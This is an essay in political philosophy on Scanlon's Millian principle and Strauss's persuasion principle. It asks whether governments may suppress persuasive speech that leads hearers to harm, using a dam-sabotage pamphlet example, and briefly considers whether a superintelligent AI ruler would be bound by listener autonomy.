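# When Speech Persuades Someone to Do Harm: Listener Autonomy, the Responsibility of Hearers, and Whether a Superintelligent Ruler Would Be Bound by It

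## What does it mean to hold the hearer responsible and not the speaker?

A libel can cost someone a job, and a published recipe can help a poisoner. Speech can also do harm by persuading, when one adult gives another reasons for a harmful act and the other finds the reasons good and acts on them. Political philosophers and constitutional lawyers have long debated what a government may do about such persuasion. One liberal tradition holds that the person who acts is responsible for the act, and that the government may not silence the speaker merely because the speech convinced somebody. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon stated this view in an influential form in 1972, calling it the Millian principle. The legal scholar David Strauss added the persuasion principle in *Persuasion, Autonomy, and Freedom of Expression* (1991). Both appealed to listener autonomy, meaning a hearer's standing to decide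 for themselves what to believe and which reasons to act on. The tradition is strongest in the United States. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Freedom of Speech*, virtually no other liberal democracy shares the demanding American legal position.

Suppose someone prints a pamphlet arguing that people ought to destroy a dam because it drowned a valley, it is killing the river, and petitions have failed. The pamphlet contains no plans of the dam and no advice about explosives. A month later, an adult reader who has thought the argument over and come to agree with it tries to blow up the dam, which has villages downstream.

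On almost any view, the reader is responsible for the attempt, even though the idea came from somebody else. What the authorities may do about the pamphlet, which is still circulating, is a separate question, but "the hearer is responsible, not the speaker" seems to settle both.

### Three claims in one slogan

People who use the slogan may have any of these in mind:

- The author is not to blame for the attempt on the dam.
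- The danger to the dam may not serve as a reason for suppressing the pamphlet.
- Suppressing the pamphlet wrongs the people who would have read it.

Suppose the author is blameless because they wrote the pamphlet as an exercise for an ethics seminar and somebody else left copies on a bus. This doesn't settle whether the authorities may suppress the copies. Health authorities sometimes confine people who did nothing wrong in catching a disease, because prevention requires only a danger, not someone to blame. Someone who reasons this way may also think that readers have no complaint, since nobody has a claim to hear the case for flooding villages. So the claim about blame can be true even if the other two are false, that is, even if the authorities may suppress the pamphlet and doing so wrongs no reader.

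Now suppose the author wanted the villages flooded. Most people would blame such an author for what followed. One could still forbid officials to suppress the pamphlet as dangerous, because officials with that power will soon find danger in every pamphlet that criticises them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the general point that people may have a moral duty to refrain from some harmful kind of speech, even if letting the state enforce that duty may be too risky. This argument does not depend on suppression wronging readers, who might lose nothing by missing this particular pamphlet.

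The claim about readers can also hold on its own. Seizing the pamphlet may treat adults like children and give them a real grievance, even if the villages are large and the government has no other way to save them. In that case the danger does count as a reason for seizing it, and outweighs the grievance, whatever one thinks of the author. Philosophers can disagree about whether the government still wrongs its readers, but it owes them an explanation that it would not owe if they had no grievance.

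Of the three claims, the one about blame looks the weakest. In course notes published by MIT OpenCourseWare, a lecturer asks whether someone who advises a bank robber is less responsible for the robbery than the driver of the getaway car. If not, a defense of the pamphlet that rests entirely on its author's innocence is hard to sustain. This example does not weaken a defense based on either of the other two claims.

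### What the authorities can do

An authority that fears for the dam has more than one thing it can try:

- It can suppress the pamphlet, by seizing copies, blocking publication or punishing the author afterwards.
- It can answer the pamphlet, with engineers' figures or with letters from the people downstream. This is counter-speech.
- It can guard the dam.
- It can stop the act, for instance by arresting the reader on the access road with a van full of dynamite.
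- It can punish the reader.

The two principles restrict only suppression, so a government that obeyed them could still use every other measure on the list. That makes the tradition less reckless than it may sound. But guards cost money, a reply may never reach the one reader who matters, and punishment can come after the flood. The dispute is about cases in which suppression would have prevented the harm and the other measures would not.

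Answering speech and suppressing it can be hard to tell apart in practice. Lang (2018), in *Free Speech and Liberal Community*, discusses a quarrel at Yale University in 2015, when a faculty member, Erika Christakis, questioned official advice against offensive Halloween costumes. Hundreds of people signed an open letter against Christakis, who eventually had to give up a post in a student residence. Lang points out that one can read the protest as an attack on Christakis's freedom to speak or as a further, angrier turn in the same conversation. The same doubt could arise over the dam. A minister who calls the pamphlet wicked nonsense is answering it, but one who adds that the printer's licence comes up for renewal in the spring is also threatening the printer.

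Lawyers also distinguish limits on what a speaker says from limits on the time, place and manner of saying it. If a town bans loudspeakers after ten at night, the author may not broadcast the pamphlet at midnight, and the water company may not broadcast its reply either. A ban on all discussion of dams would limit content. A ban only on arguments for destroying them would single out a viewpoint, which free speech theorists regard as even harder to justify. The Congressional Research Service's *Freedom of Speech and Press* explains that under American law, the government must show that a content limit on protected speech promotes a compelling interest by the least restrictive means. The loudspeaker rule conflicts with neither principle, because the case for it doesn't depend on whether anybody finds the pamphlet convincing.

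### Mill's difficulty

The problem is older than either principle. Scanlon named his after the English philosopher John Stuart Mill, who published *On Liberty* in 1859. In its first chapter, Mill allows society to use compulsion against an adult only "to prevent harm to others" (Mill, 2022). Society may argue with adults for their own good but never force them. This harm principle rules out paternalism, which is interference with people for their own benefit.

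An objection to paternalism does not obviously protect the pamphlet. Censoring it may feel paternalistic, since officials decide what adults can safely read, but the officials who seize the copies are protecting the villagers, not the readers. A defender of the pamphlet therefore needs a further reason. Listener autonomy may provide one, because it concerns the reader's standing to judge the pamphlet's argument, and the reader has that standing, if at all, even when somebody else's safety is at stake.

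Mill's second chapter, on discussion, allows much less censorship than his first would suggest. He writes of the power to silence opinions that "The best government has no more title to it than the worst." He had already conceded that publishing an opinion "concerns other people", but still grouped it with freedom of thought because it was almost as important and rested largely on the same reasons. Schauer (2011), in *On the Relation Between Chapters One and Two*, objects that communication plainly can cause harm in the ordinary sense, such as by persuading people to commit antisocial acts. It is therefore unclear whether Mill saw free discussion as an application of the harm principle or as an exception to it.

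In *Mill on Liberty, Speech, and the Free Society*, Jacobson (2000) argues that the usual reading of Mill creates a dilemma. Either speech never harms anyone, which is absurd, or it falls under the harm principle and officials may weigh the harms and benefits of each pamphlet. The philosopher David Lewis, whom Jacobson quotes, thought that expressing an opinion affects third parties partly because of what a convert might do, and the man with the dynamite is such a convert.

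Lang notes that, for Mill, harm to others is necessary but not sufficient to justify interference, so harmful speech becomes a candidate for regulation and considerations of utility decide the rest. Whether the pamphlet is protected would then depend on a calculation of utility, and Lang grants that this reading fits badly with Mill's inflexible tone. Jacobson instead takes Mill to begin from basic rights, including free speech, which forbid prohibition even when it would prevent harm. This reading fits Mill's tone, but it depends on explaining why anyone should have a right that strong. A theory of listener autonomy is one attempt to do so.

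Mill may have protected less speech than his admirers and the Millian principle do. His rule that "Whatever it is permitted to do, it must be permitted to advise to do" covers advice to gamble, which harms nobody but the gambler, but not advice to blow up a dam. He also let the law punish someone who denounces corn-dealers to an angry mob outside a corn-dealer's house. The strongest evidence is a footnote about the British government's prosecutions in 1858 of people who had circulated the doctrine that killing a tyrant is lawful. Mill wanted the fullest liberty to profess that doctrine, but he thought the law might punish instigation to a specific killing, only if an overt act had followed and someone could show at least a probable connection between the two. The pamphlet is about one particular dam, an attempt followed, and the connection is more than probable. If the pamphlet counts as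 instigation, and it is fair to extend the footnote from tyrants to dams, Mill would have let a court punish its author.

### Holmes's challenge

In *Abrams v. United States* (1919), decided sixty years after *On Liberty*, the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the convictions of five immigrants from Russia who had printed about five thousand leaflets in New York during the First World War and thrown some of them from a window. One leaflet called for a general strike and told munitions workers that they were making bullets to murder their own people. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes dissented, objecting to twenty-year sentences for two leaflets, but he also stated the case for censorship. He wrote that persecution for the expression of opinions seemed to him "perfectly logical", because people who have no doubt of their premises or their power, and who want a result with all their heart, will naturally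 write their wishes into law and sweep away opposition.

Holmes answered that many beliefs people once fought for have been overturned, and that people who notice this may come to think they will do better by letting ideas compete for acceptance. This is a good answer when the premises are open to doubt. It is a weaker defense of the dam pamphlet, because very few people doubt that flooding a village is bad, and because Holmes took for granted in the same opinion that the state may punish persuasion to murder.

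Scanlon (2003), in *A theory of freedom of expression*, a reprint of the 1972 paper, begins with Holmes's remark and ends the quotation at the word "But", just before Holmes's own reply. Scanlon reads the remark as a charge that freedom of expression is irrational, because it protects some acts even though they lead to harms that would normally justify legal penalties. A philosophical defence has to explain how that protection can make sense. Scanlon looks for the explanation in the autonomy of citizens and does not rely on Holmes's doubt.

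Other theorists defend free speech on different grounds. According to listener theories, suppression wrongs the audience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a ban on Marx's *Capital*. Because Marx is dead, the people with the gravest complaint are the living adults who might want to read the book. Speaker theories begin from the author's interest in saying what they think. Baker (2011), whose work belongs largely to this family, argues in *Autonomy and Free Speech* that law is legitimate only if it respects autonomy, and that this requires broad freedom of speech, political or not, as a limit on majority rule. Democracy theorists protect speech because citizens who govern themselves have to be free to argue about what the law should be. A pamphlet about a public dam fits that description, but its advice to use dynamite instead of voting fits less well. Theories of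 distrust rest on the likelihood that governments will abuse any power to censor, as they did when they used sedition laws against war protesters.

Distrust is probably the easiest of these grounds to accept, because it requires no particular view of autonomy or democracy. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, it cannot explain why a thoroughly trustworthy and competent government should respect free speech.

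The reason for opposing suppression matters more when a ruler is more trustworthy than any human government has been. Suppose the ruler is a superintelligent AI, far more capable than any human and committed to respecting human autonomy. It correctly predicts that the pamphlet will lead one reader to attack the dam, and it has no rivals it wants to silence. Holmes addressed his defense of free speech to people who have learned to doubt themselves. Mill's argument from fallibility concerned what "a being with human faculties" can be sure of, and this ruler's faculties aren't human. The case against suppression may therefore not apply here if it rests on the failings of human governments. But if it rests on readers' right to judge for themselves, the ruler has no more right to seize the pamphlet than a town council would.

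## What does Scanlon's Millian principle forbid, and how does he argue for it?

In his 1972 paper, Scanlon argues that some of the reasons governments give for restricting expression should not count toward justifying a restriction, even when the facts behind them are true. Most defenses of free speech start instead by defining a class of acts, usually called "speech," and then explain why a government should leave those acts alone, an approach Scanlon considers and abandons.

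### Why start from the government's reasons?

Scanlon defines an act of expression as any act by which someone intends to communicate a proposition or an attitude to somebody else. This includes the dam pamphlet, marches, mime and some bombings. The reader who attacks the dam may well intend to communicate something to the water company. Nobody wants to protect the attack for that reason, so a theory of protected acts needs a narrower class than acts of expression.

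The traditional distinction between speech and action doesn't pick out the acts that defenders of free speech want to protect. They want to protect mime and print, which aren't speech in the everyday sense, and few of them object when a library enforces silence or a court punishes perjury. One could invent a technical sense of "speech" that sorts these cases correctly. But whoever wrote the definition would first have to decide which cases deserved protection, so the definition could not explain why they deserved it.

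Scanlon therefore looks at the ways in which a harm can fail to justify a law. The disadvantages of preventing the harm may exceed the benefits, or the law may violate somebody's rights. In both cases the harm is still a reason for the law, but something else outweighs it. If the people the law would restrain aren't responsible for the harm, however, it was never a good reason for restraining them. Scanlon wants a principle that works in this last way, by excluding certain harms from consideration altogether, just as a judge excludes a forced confession from a trial however convincing it is.

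According to course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, the principle may leave a government free to interfere with an act for one reason but not for another. If the author of the pamphlet scatters ten thousand copies from a light aircraft, the town can impose a fine for littering. Suppose the usual fine is £50, but a magistrate alarmed by how persuasive the pamphlet is raises it to £5,000. On Scanlon's view, nothing justifies the extra £4,950. The excluded harms may not form even "part of a justification", so officials can't add them to a legitimate reason that is too weak by itself.

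Kyritsis (2022), in the encyclopedia entry *Freedom of speech*, contrasts this approach with that of the philosopher Matthew Kramer. Kramer first identifies communicative activity, then forbids governments to restrict it because of effects that depend on its being communicative. Since his rule applies only to communication, it must settle what counts as communication, whereas Scanlon can leave that vague. Scanlon's principle would not protect a saboteur who insists that an explosion was a statement, because the government's reason for forbidding explosions has nothing to do with whom they might convince.

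### Harms that a government may count

Scanlon accepts that expression can cause harm and that a government may take some of this harm into account. Before he states his principle, he collects cases in which the harm is clearly a reason for restricting expression, though he leaves open whether it is serious enough to justify a restriction.

- Expression can do physical damage. A loud voice can shatter glass or set off an avalanche, whatever the words are.
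- It can cause fear or shock. Scanlon mentions a bomb scare that draws attention to a cause, and a street-theatre bank robbery that looks at first like the real thing.
- It can turn people against someone, as libel does, or spoil a defendant's chance of a fair trial.
- A false shout of "fire" in a crowded theatre can start a panic.
- An order, a threat or a signal between accomplices can bring about somebody else's crime.
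- Expression can give people the means to do harm.

MIT OpenCourseWare discusses a case in which American courts in 1978 upheld the right of neo-Nazis to march through a neighbourhood where Holocaust survivors lived. Scanlon's principle cannot decide such a case by itself, because it lets a government count the residents' distress as a harm. Anyone who defends the ruling has to argue that the distress was not enough to justify stopping the march, or find some other principle.

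To illustrate the last item on the list, Scanlon imagines a misanthropic inventor who discovers how to make nerve gas at home from household ingredients. A government could surely stop the inventor from handing out the gas in spray cans. Scanlon thinks it could just as properly stop the inventor from printing the recipe on handbills or reading it on television. Either way, the inventor gives almost anyone who wants to kill people the means to do it, and it makes no difference that the recipe is conveyed in words.

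He then describes a theological tract that splits a church and leads to a bloody civil war. He stipulates that the tract would reduce public safety about as much as the recipe would, and that officials could predict this just as reliably. Yet he says the predicted deaths are no reason at all to ban the tract. He says the same of political propaganda effective enough to undermine the government's authority.

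Scanlon expects most people to find this pair of verdicts plausible, though anyone who would also ban the tract already disagrees with him. The verdicts differ because the two documents lead to deaths in different ways. The recipe gives the means to people who already want to kill, whereas the tract gives people what they take to be good reasons for fighting. The number of deaths and the reliability of the prediction can't explain the verdicts, since Scanlon made both equal, and neither can the distinction between speech and action, since both documents are print. Scanlon concludes that the difference between reasons and means matters more than the difference between speech and action.

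In *Expression, Tolerance, and Autonomy*, a sympathetic restatement of the 1972 view, Godfrey-Smith (2026) remarks that Scanlon had to do some "footwork" to keep the nerve gas recipe outside his principle, and that military secrets raise a related problem. Scanlon probably did decide to ban the recipe first and then word the principle to allow the ban, as philosophers often do. But he also finds the same distinction in ordinary criminal law, which makes it look less contrived than if it were useful only for nerve gas.

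### Advising a bank robber

Scanlon holds that if one adult tells another to rob a bank and the other does it, the adviser is not legally responsible for the robbery, and the law could not properly make the advice a separate crime. He thinks this remains true even if the adviser also argues that people should rob banks, that they should rob this bank in particular, and that this listener has a right to the money. A pamphlet about one named dam therefore has as much protection as a treatise on dams in general. Scanlon may be more permissive about instigation than Mill was.

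Scanlon's verdict would change if the listener were a child or a legally incompetent adult, and the adviser knew this or should have known it. It would also change if the adviser were the listener's superior in a gang and gave an order that the gang would enforce, or if the adviser went beyond advice and helped with the preparations, for example by supplying a key or the combination of the safe.

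Scanlon explains these differences by pointing to the hearer's own judgment. People who act on reasons they got from someone else are acting on what they have come to believe and have judged to be a sufficient basis for acting, so their judgment has "superseded" the speaker's contribution. A robber's decision to go ahead does not supersede the contribution of a key in this way, because the robber still needs the key to open the lock.

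Orders backed by threats are a little harder to classify, because a threat gives the listener a reason to obey. If a gang leader will break your legs unless you rob a bank, robbing it becomes more sensible. The notes from MIT OpenCourseWare suggest that the difference may be between pointing out a person's reasons and changing them. The gang leader has created a new reason, while an adviser who argues that the bank cheated its customers has only drawn attention to a fact that the listener may find relevant. On this account, the law can also punish someone who pays for a robbery, even if the robber considered the offer carefully and judged it a good one.

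Scanlon concludes that incitement and conspiracy, as legal offenses, must involve something more than giving persuasive reasons to a competent adult, but he does not say what. He also declines to base the principle on the claim that advisers aren't responsible. A government could ban the nerve gas recipe even if the inventor did not count as an accomplice in any of the murders, so a lack of responsibility can't be what protects the adviser or the author of the tract.

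In *Autonomy, Freedom of Speech and Mental Contamination*, a doctoral thesis critical of the principle, Moles Velazquez (2007) finds two arguments that Scanlon's paper doesn't clearly separate. One is about hearers' responsibility for what they believe and do, and the other is about the relation between autonomous citizens and their government. The bank robbery example belongs to the argument about responsibility. It makes the distinction between reasons and means look natural, but given what Scanlon says about the recipe, the proof has to come from the argument about government.

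### What the principle excludes

The principle itself names two harms that may never count in favour of a legal restriction on expression, even if they would not have happened without the expression:

- harm that people suffer by coming to hold false beliefs because of what they heard or read;
- harm that results when people act on what they heard or read, provided that the expression contributed merely by leading them to think the act worth doing, or by making them more inclined to think so.

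"Legal restriction" here includes lawsuits as well as criminal penalties. If the dam had burst, the villagers could not have recovered damages from the author on the ground that the pamphlet had convinced the reader.

The word "merely" limits the clause about persuaded acts. Almost any help with a crime also makes the crime more attractive. Someone who learns the combination of a safe may decide for the first time that robbing the bank is worth the trouble. The clause still doesn't protect the person who reveals the combination, a case raised in the notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, because the combination also lets the robber open the safe. The connection between the words and the robbery then doesn't consist merely in persuasion, so the government may count the harm as a reason to restrict the speech.

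The clause about false beliefs is also narrow. It excludes only the harm that believers themselves suffer by being wrong. When a newspaper falsely reports rats in a baker's flour, the readers hold the false belief but the baker suffers, so the clause does not stop a court from compensating the baker. However, most of the baker's loss is lost trade, and the customers stay away because the report has convinced them to buy their bread elsewhere. That looks like harm from persuaded acts, which a court may not count under the other clause. Scanlon could reply that a bad reputation is harmful even if every customer keeps coming. This would permit part of the law of libel, but not obviously damages for lost trade. According to Godfrey-Smith, Scanlon later thought the 1972 view too permissive about libel.

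The distinction between reasons and means is harder to apply to information that both persuades and helps. In an example from MIT OpenCourseWare, an adviser tells the robber that a certain bank has lax security. This is a reason for choosing that bank, and it is also useful to know once inside. The word "merely" appears to exclude such information from protection, since information that helped did not merely persuade. But an argument for attacking a particular target usually has to describe the target, and a good description often helps the attacker. Suppose the pamphlet complains that the water company hasn't repaired the dam's east wall in fifteen years. This is evidence of the company's contempt for the valley, and it also suggests where to put the dynamite. If every such fact removed an argument's protection, the principle would mainly protect vague arguments.

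The principle is more useful if officials have to ask what the information contributed. If the local newspaper had already reported the state of the east wall, or the attacker attacked the west wall, the pamphlet contributed to the attack only by convincing the attacker. If the author had obtained the facts from a confidential survey and the attacker relied on them, the pamphlet also provided the means. Officials who want to ban the pamphlet before any attack would have to predict what its information would contribute, and they'd be tempted to find that every fact would be useful.

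Moles Velazquez objects more generally that whether something is a means or an end depends on how one describes it. Looting the British Museum may be someone's goal, if they think its contents belong to everybody. Under another description, the looting is only a means to global justice, which will require looting many other museums. Moles Velazquez infers that the principle would protect the argument for looting under the first description but not under the second.

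This is a fair point about descriptions, but the inference doesn't follow. Scanlon separates convincing people that an act is worth doing from making them able to do it, which is different from separating ends from means. Someone who says that looting the museum would advance global justice is describing the looting as a means, but is still arguing that it's worthwhile. A plan of the museum's alarm system helps the looters whatever their ultimate goal is.

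### The argument from autonomy

Scanlon derives the principle from an idea about political authority that he traces to Kant and others. The derivation can be set out in eight steps:

1. The powers of a legitimate government are limited to those that citizens could recognise while still regarding themselves as equal, autonomous, rational agents.
2. Autonomous people regard themselves as sovereign in deciding what to believe and in weighing reasons for action. They may rely on other people's judgment, but only if they have reasons of their own for thinking it reliable.
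3. A law that protects people from false beliefs by restricting expression has to keep certain views from them while they might still find those views convincing.
4. To accept such a law, citizens would have to let the government decide that a view is false and then prevent them from hearing the case for it, even if they wanted to hear it.
5. They could still insist on making up their own minds, but they would be doing so with evidence that the government had selected to support one conclusion.
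6. Autonomous people could not recognise a government's right to do this. The harm of false belief therefore cannot justify restricting expression.
7. Whether to obey a particular law is also something that autonomous people decide for themselves. If the government bans arguments for breaking the law, it takes away grounds that they need for an independent decision.
8. The government therefore cannot justify a ban by pointing to the crimes that the banned arguments would persuade people to commit.

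Scanlon deliberately uses a weak notion of autonomy in the second step. People can be autonomous in this sense without being especially rational or well informed, and even while someone is coercing them. When the government threatens to imprison anyone who attacks the dam, it adds a consideration against the attack and leaves each potential attacker to weigh it, whereas seizing the pamphlet takes considerations away. Scanlon can therefore allow governments to punish crimes severely and still forbid them to suppress the arguments for committing those crimes.

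A stronger idea of autonomy might have ruled out the criminal law as well. In 1970, the philosopher Robert Paul Wolff argued that autonomous people could not acknowledge any duty to obey a state simply because it commands them. Scanlon's citizens, by contrast, can believe they have a strong reason to obey the law because it is the law. They remain autonomous as long as they don't let the existence of a law settle what they will do.

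Scanlon's idea of autonomy is so weak that it can support only an argument about hearers. An author whom the government threatens with prison can still weigh prison against publication, just as a potential bomber can weigh prison against bombing. The author has therefore lost no autonomy in Scanlon's sense, but the readers have lost something, because the argument never reaches them. In *Why Not Base Free Speech on Autonomy or Democracy?* (2011), Scanlon confirms that he had been thinking of audiences and their responsibility for their own beliefs, although by then he considered the appeal to autonomy a mistake.

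The argument depends mostly on the fifth step, about selected evidence. One objection, in the notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, is that everybody makes decisions with incomplete information, and this doesn't seem to prevent them from acting autonomously. But evidence that happens to be missing is different from evidence that someone has removed. A juror never learns everything about a crime and can allow for that. If the prosecutor has secretly sent home the most persuasive defense witnesses, however, the missing evidence all favors the defense, and the juror has no idea how strong it was. Scanlon assumes that people who defend a belief as reasonable must be able to say that their grounds for it aren't obviously skewed. Citizens couldn't say this about any question on which a censor had acted.

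But a ban on one pamphlet may skew the evidence very little. Someone allowed to read forty books against dams but not a forty-first can still form a sound opinion about dams. Scanlon could answer that his argument is about what the government has a right to do, and that a right to remove one book because it might convince people is also a right to remove the other forty. Similarly, according to the notes, Scanlon thinks the threat to autonomy comes from certain principles of justification and not from the effects of intervention. So he can't defend the principle by pointing to how ignorant censorship makes people, and a government can't defeat it by showing that its own censorship is light.

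He doesn't need to show that free discussion leads people to the truth either. Mill's case for discussion relied heavily on its benefits, such as helping people discover truths and understand them better. Scanlon hoped that governments would do more good than harm by observing the principle, but his argument doesn't depend on that. Even if a censor made people's beliefs more accurate on average, those people would still be deciding on evidence that the censor had picked to produce a result.

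The seventh step extends the argument from beliefs to crimes. A ban on the pamphlet doesn't oblige anyone to believe that the dam should stand, just as a ban on a false theory doesn't oblige anyone to reject the theory. In both cases the government lets people reach their own conclusion, but only after removing much of the case for one side. Almost everyone will conclude that people should obey the law against blowing up dams, so a government might ask what is lost if they hear only the other side. But Scanlon's argument would apply equally to laws that deserve less respect. In his *Letter from Birmingham Jail* (1963), Martin Luther King defended breaking unjust laws, and a government with a general power to ban arguments for lawbreaking could have banned the letter too.

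However, the two halves of the argument differ in whom the restriction protects. A law against misleading people restricts what readers may see to protect those same readers, while a ban on the pamphlet restricts readers to protect villagers, who might reasonably want a say in which powers autonomous citizens would grant. In arguing for the clause about persuaded acts, Scanlon considers citizens only as people who have to decide whether to obey.

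One can also reject the argument's first step, a claim about legitimate government from which everything else follows. Scanlon doesn't defend this claim, as the MIT OpenCourseWare notes point out. Some people think governments earn their authority by keeping citizens safe or by winning fair elections. They may agree with everything Scanlon says about autonomy and still see no reason for it to set an absolute limit on what a government may do.

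### Friends who screen your reading

It can be very sensible for autonomous people to ask someone else to filter what they read, even if they can't rely on evidence that others have selected. Scanlon imagines a person who knows he has a fatal weakness for certain kinds of bad argument and authorises his friends to keep from him information that might lead him away from their advice. For instance, someone who has lost money in three pyramid schemes might ask two level-headed friends to intercept all investment brochures for the next six months.

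Scanlon sees no conflict with autonomy here. The person enters the arrangement voluntarily and for a limited time, can review it periodically, and bases it on what they know about themselves and their friends. They have good grounds for thinking that the evidence that reaches them is a sound basis for judgment, so it isn't suspect as a censor's selection would be. Moles Velazquez compares such agreements to Ulysses having his crew tie him to the mast so that he could listen to the Sirens without steering towards them. The MIT OpenCourseWare notes suggest comparing them with Mill's discussion of voluntary slavery. Mill denied that people could use their freedom to give it up permanently, and an agreement with friends avoids that problem if it is reviewed periodically.

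The friends could even be government officials. A government could keep a register of people who had asked not to receive pamphlets about dams, and could delete a name on request. Scanlon denies only that a government's normal powers could include the right to impose such an arrangement on everybody whenever the legislature thought it advisable.

One reason is that the citizens haven't agreed to it, and the other is that they can't judge first-hand how reliable the officials are. The victim of the pyramid schemes has known these friends for years, has watched them turn down bad investments, and can compare their record with the victim's own losses. A citizen usually knows very little about the people who would be reading the pamphlets, and doesn't choose them individually.

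Scanlon considers a good objection to this. If autonomous citizens might accept a general argument for obeying the state's commands, as he admits, they might also accept a general argument that the state is in the best position to decide which advice people should ignore. He replies that such an argument would have to cover all states of a certain kind, whoever was in office, and all their citizens, so at best it would be true on average and in the long run. It would not be rational to keep trusting the average after learning, for example, that the minister who decides about pamphlets owns shares in the water company.

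This reply is convincing for the governments most people know, but it makes part of the case against censorship depend on what citizens can find out about the censor. If a government had a long public record of judging pamphlets accurately, some citizens would have good grounds for trusting its selection. Those grounds might be better than the ones they have for trusting their friends, though the government still wouldn't have their consent.

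### A limit on authority

Scanlon claims only that a government's authority to prevent harm doesn't extend to preventing it by controlling people's sources of information so that they will keep certain beliefs. He resists summarising this as a right to make up one's own mind, and Godfrey-Smith quotes the passage in which Scanlon explains why. Such a right would support free expression. But if people had a right to whatever information they needed for an informed decision, the water company might violate it by keeping its inspection reports private. Scanlon describes the step from his limit on government authority to a general right to information as a long one.

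The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains the difference using the legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld's terms. If someone has a claim-right, somebody else has a duty towards them, whereas an immunity means that somebody else lacks the power to change their position in a certain way. On Scanlon's view, readers have an immunity. The government can't legitimately ban the pamphlet on the grounds that it convinces people, but nobody has a duty to give readers a copy or explain the difficult parts.

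This also explains why the principle applies to governments. A bookseller who refuses to stock the pamphlet, or a father who throws away his son's copy, may be behaving badly, but neither claims a ruler's authority to decide what citizens may hear. Godfrey-Smith would like a broader version that also covers institutional rules and social norms. Because that version can't rest on the limits of state authority, Godfrey-Smith bases it on the special status of making up one's own mind. Godfrey-Smith acknowledges that once free expression depends on something valuable, it becomes harder to explain why officials may not weigh that value against others.

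The principle also leaves a government free to do many things that nobody would call respecting free speech. A government could ban all marches because they hold up the traffic and all posters because they are messy, and it could limit newspapers to a page a week to save trees. None of these reasons refers to false beliefs or persuaded acts. Scanlon thinks that such policies would be intolerable, and he adds three further requirements that can condemn them:

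- The government must strike a reasonable balance between the value of various kinds of expression and other goods, such as clean streets.
- It must distribute access to the means of expression fairly. A town that lets unpopular groups march only if they can pay for their own policing may fail this test.
- It must respect special rights, and in particular the political rights that citizens can't exercise without some way of making their views known.

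These requirements involve weighing and can vary from one society to another. The Millian principle rules out the same justifications for restricting speech in every society, without any weighing, although Scanlon admits that a sufficiently grave emergency might justify suspending it. It does not settle questions such as how much traffic a march may hold up.

### The dam pamphlet with gate codes

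The original pamphlet contains an argument but no practical help. Under the Millian principle, the government therefore cannot justify seizing the remaining copies by citing the attack on the dam or the likelihood of another. This holds even if the author hoped for an attack and the police predicted its exact date. If the pamphlet also gets the facts about the river wrong, the government may publish corrections, but it may not ban the pamphlet to protect readers from being misled.

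Now suppose a new edition has the same argument on the front and, on the back, the codes that open the gates on the dam's service road. The codes give people the means to get through the gates whether or not they have read the argument, so the government may forbid the author to print them for the same reason it may forbid the nerve gas recipe.

This alone doesn't permit the government to destroy the whole edition. If blacking out the back page would remove the danger from the codes, any remaining danger would come from the argument, and the government may not count that. Destroying the edition might still be justified if there were no time to black out thousands of copies. If the water company changed the codes, the new edition would give an attacker no more help than the old one, and the government would have no more reason to seize it.

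The two parts of the edition can contribute unequally to an attack. One attacker may have hated the dam for years and needed only the codes. Another may have had no opinion about dams before reading the front page, and then got in by cutting the fence. Even if both did the same damage, only the first attacker's damage could count as a reason for restricting the edition.

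## How does Strauss's persuasion principle differ, and is suppression an insult to hearers?

Scanlon worked out what an idea of legitimate government implied about censorship, whereas Strauss looked for a rule that would explain the decisions of American courts. Strauss's persuasion principle is that the government may not suppress speech on the ground that it is likely to persuade people to do something that "the government considers harmful". The principle applies even when the government is right about the harm. Destroying the dam would kill people, but the government still may not seize the pamphlet on the ground that readers are likely to agree with it.

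Strauss uses "persuasion" to mean a process that appeals in some sense to reason. Even a bad argument counts if it gives hearers something to assess. He claims that the principle accounts for much of the free speech law that courts have developed under the First Amendment to the US Constitution. Judges seldom state it as a general rule, but they apply it when they refuse to accept the fear of persuasion as a reason for a law. They have done so in cases as different as political violence and the price of medicine.

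### Advocacy of crime

Writing the dam pamphlet would probably have broken a law that Ohio once had. *Free Speech and Guilty Minds* (Kendrick 2014) describes the law as punishing anyone who advocated or taught the "duty, necessity, or propriety" of violence as a means of industrial or political reform, or who displayed a book containing such advocacy. No violence had to follow, so a bookseller could have committed the offense by putting the pamphlet in the shop window, even if nobody bought it.

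The Supreme Court struck the law down in *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), holding that a state may punish advocacy of crime only when the speaker aims at imminent lawbreaking and is likely to produce it. The pamphlet's reader took a month to act, so under this rule it doesn't matter how many people the pamphlet convinces in that month, or how firmly.

The same attitude appears in civil suits for compensation. Kendrick imagines an entertainer whose song advocates violence against police officers. A listener then kills an officer, and the officer's family sues the entertainer. American courts often allow people to sue a business that carelessly made somebody else's crime easier. For example, the owners of a shopping center may face a jury because an attacker took advantage of their badly lit car park. If the law treated the entertainer like these owners, a jury would have to decide whether a reasonable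 songwriter would have foreseen a copycat. Kendrick thinks the case should fail before it reaches a jury, and infers that a principle about speech must explain why, since ordinary negligence law does not. The persuasion principle would explain it, because the song contributed to the killing only if it changed the killer's mind, whereas the poor lighting helped the attacker regardless of what the attacker believed.

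But it can't explain everything in this area. In another of Kendrick's examples, a visitor wanders into an angry crowd wearing a new shirt, unaware that people there will take its design as a provocation and start fighting. A theory that considers only hearers has no reason to treat this visitor better than a deliberate agitator, since the crowd reacts the same way to both. American law does treat the visitor better, because it punishes incitement only if the speaker intended it. So the law must rest on some concern for speakers as well as for hearers. Strauss can accept this, since he claims to explain much of the law, not all of it.

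### Truthful advertising

Until the mid-1970s, American courts treated advertising as commerce and gave it no protection as speech. That changed with *Virginia Board of Pharmacy v. Virginia Citizens Consumer Council* (1976). Virginia had forbidden pharmacists to advertise the prices of prescription drugs. The state feared that advertising accurate prices would lead customers to leave careful pharmacists for cheaper ones, until the careful ones had to cut corners or close.

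Justice Harry Blackmun, writing for the Court, replied that Virginia could set whatever professional standards it liked for pharmacists, but could not protect them by keeping their customers ignorant. He preferred to assume that "people will perceive their own best interests if only they are well enough informed". This assumption is optimistic, because some customers will regret choosing the lower price. But Blackmun also wrote that the First Amendment had already settled the choice between the danger of suppressing information and the danger that people would misuse it, and that reasoning holds even if customers choose badly.

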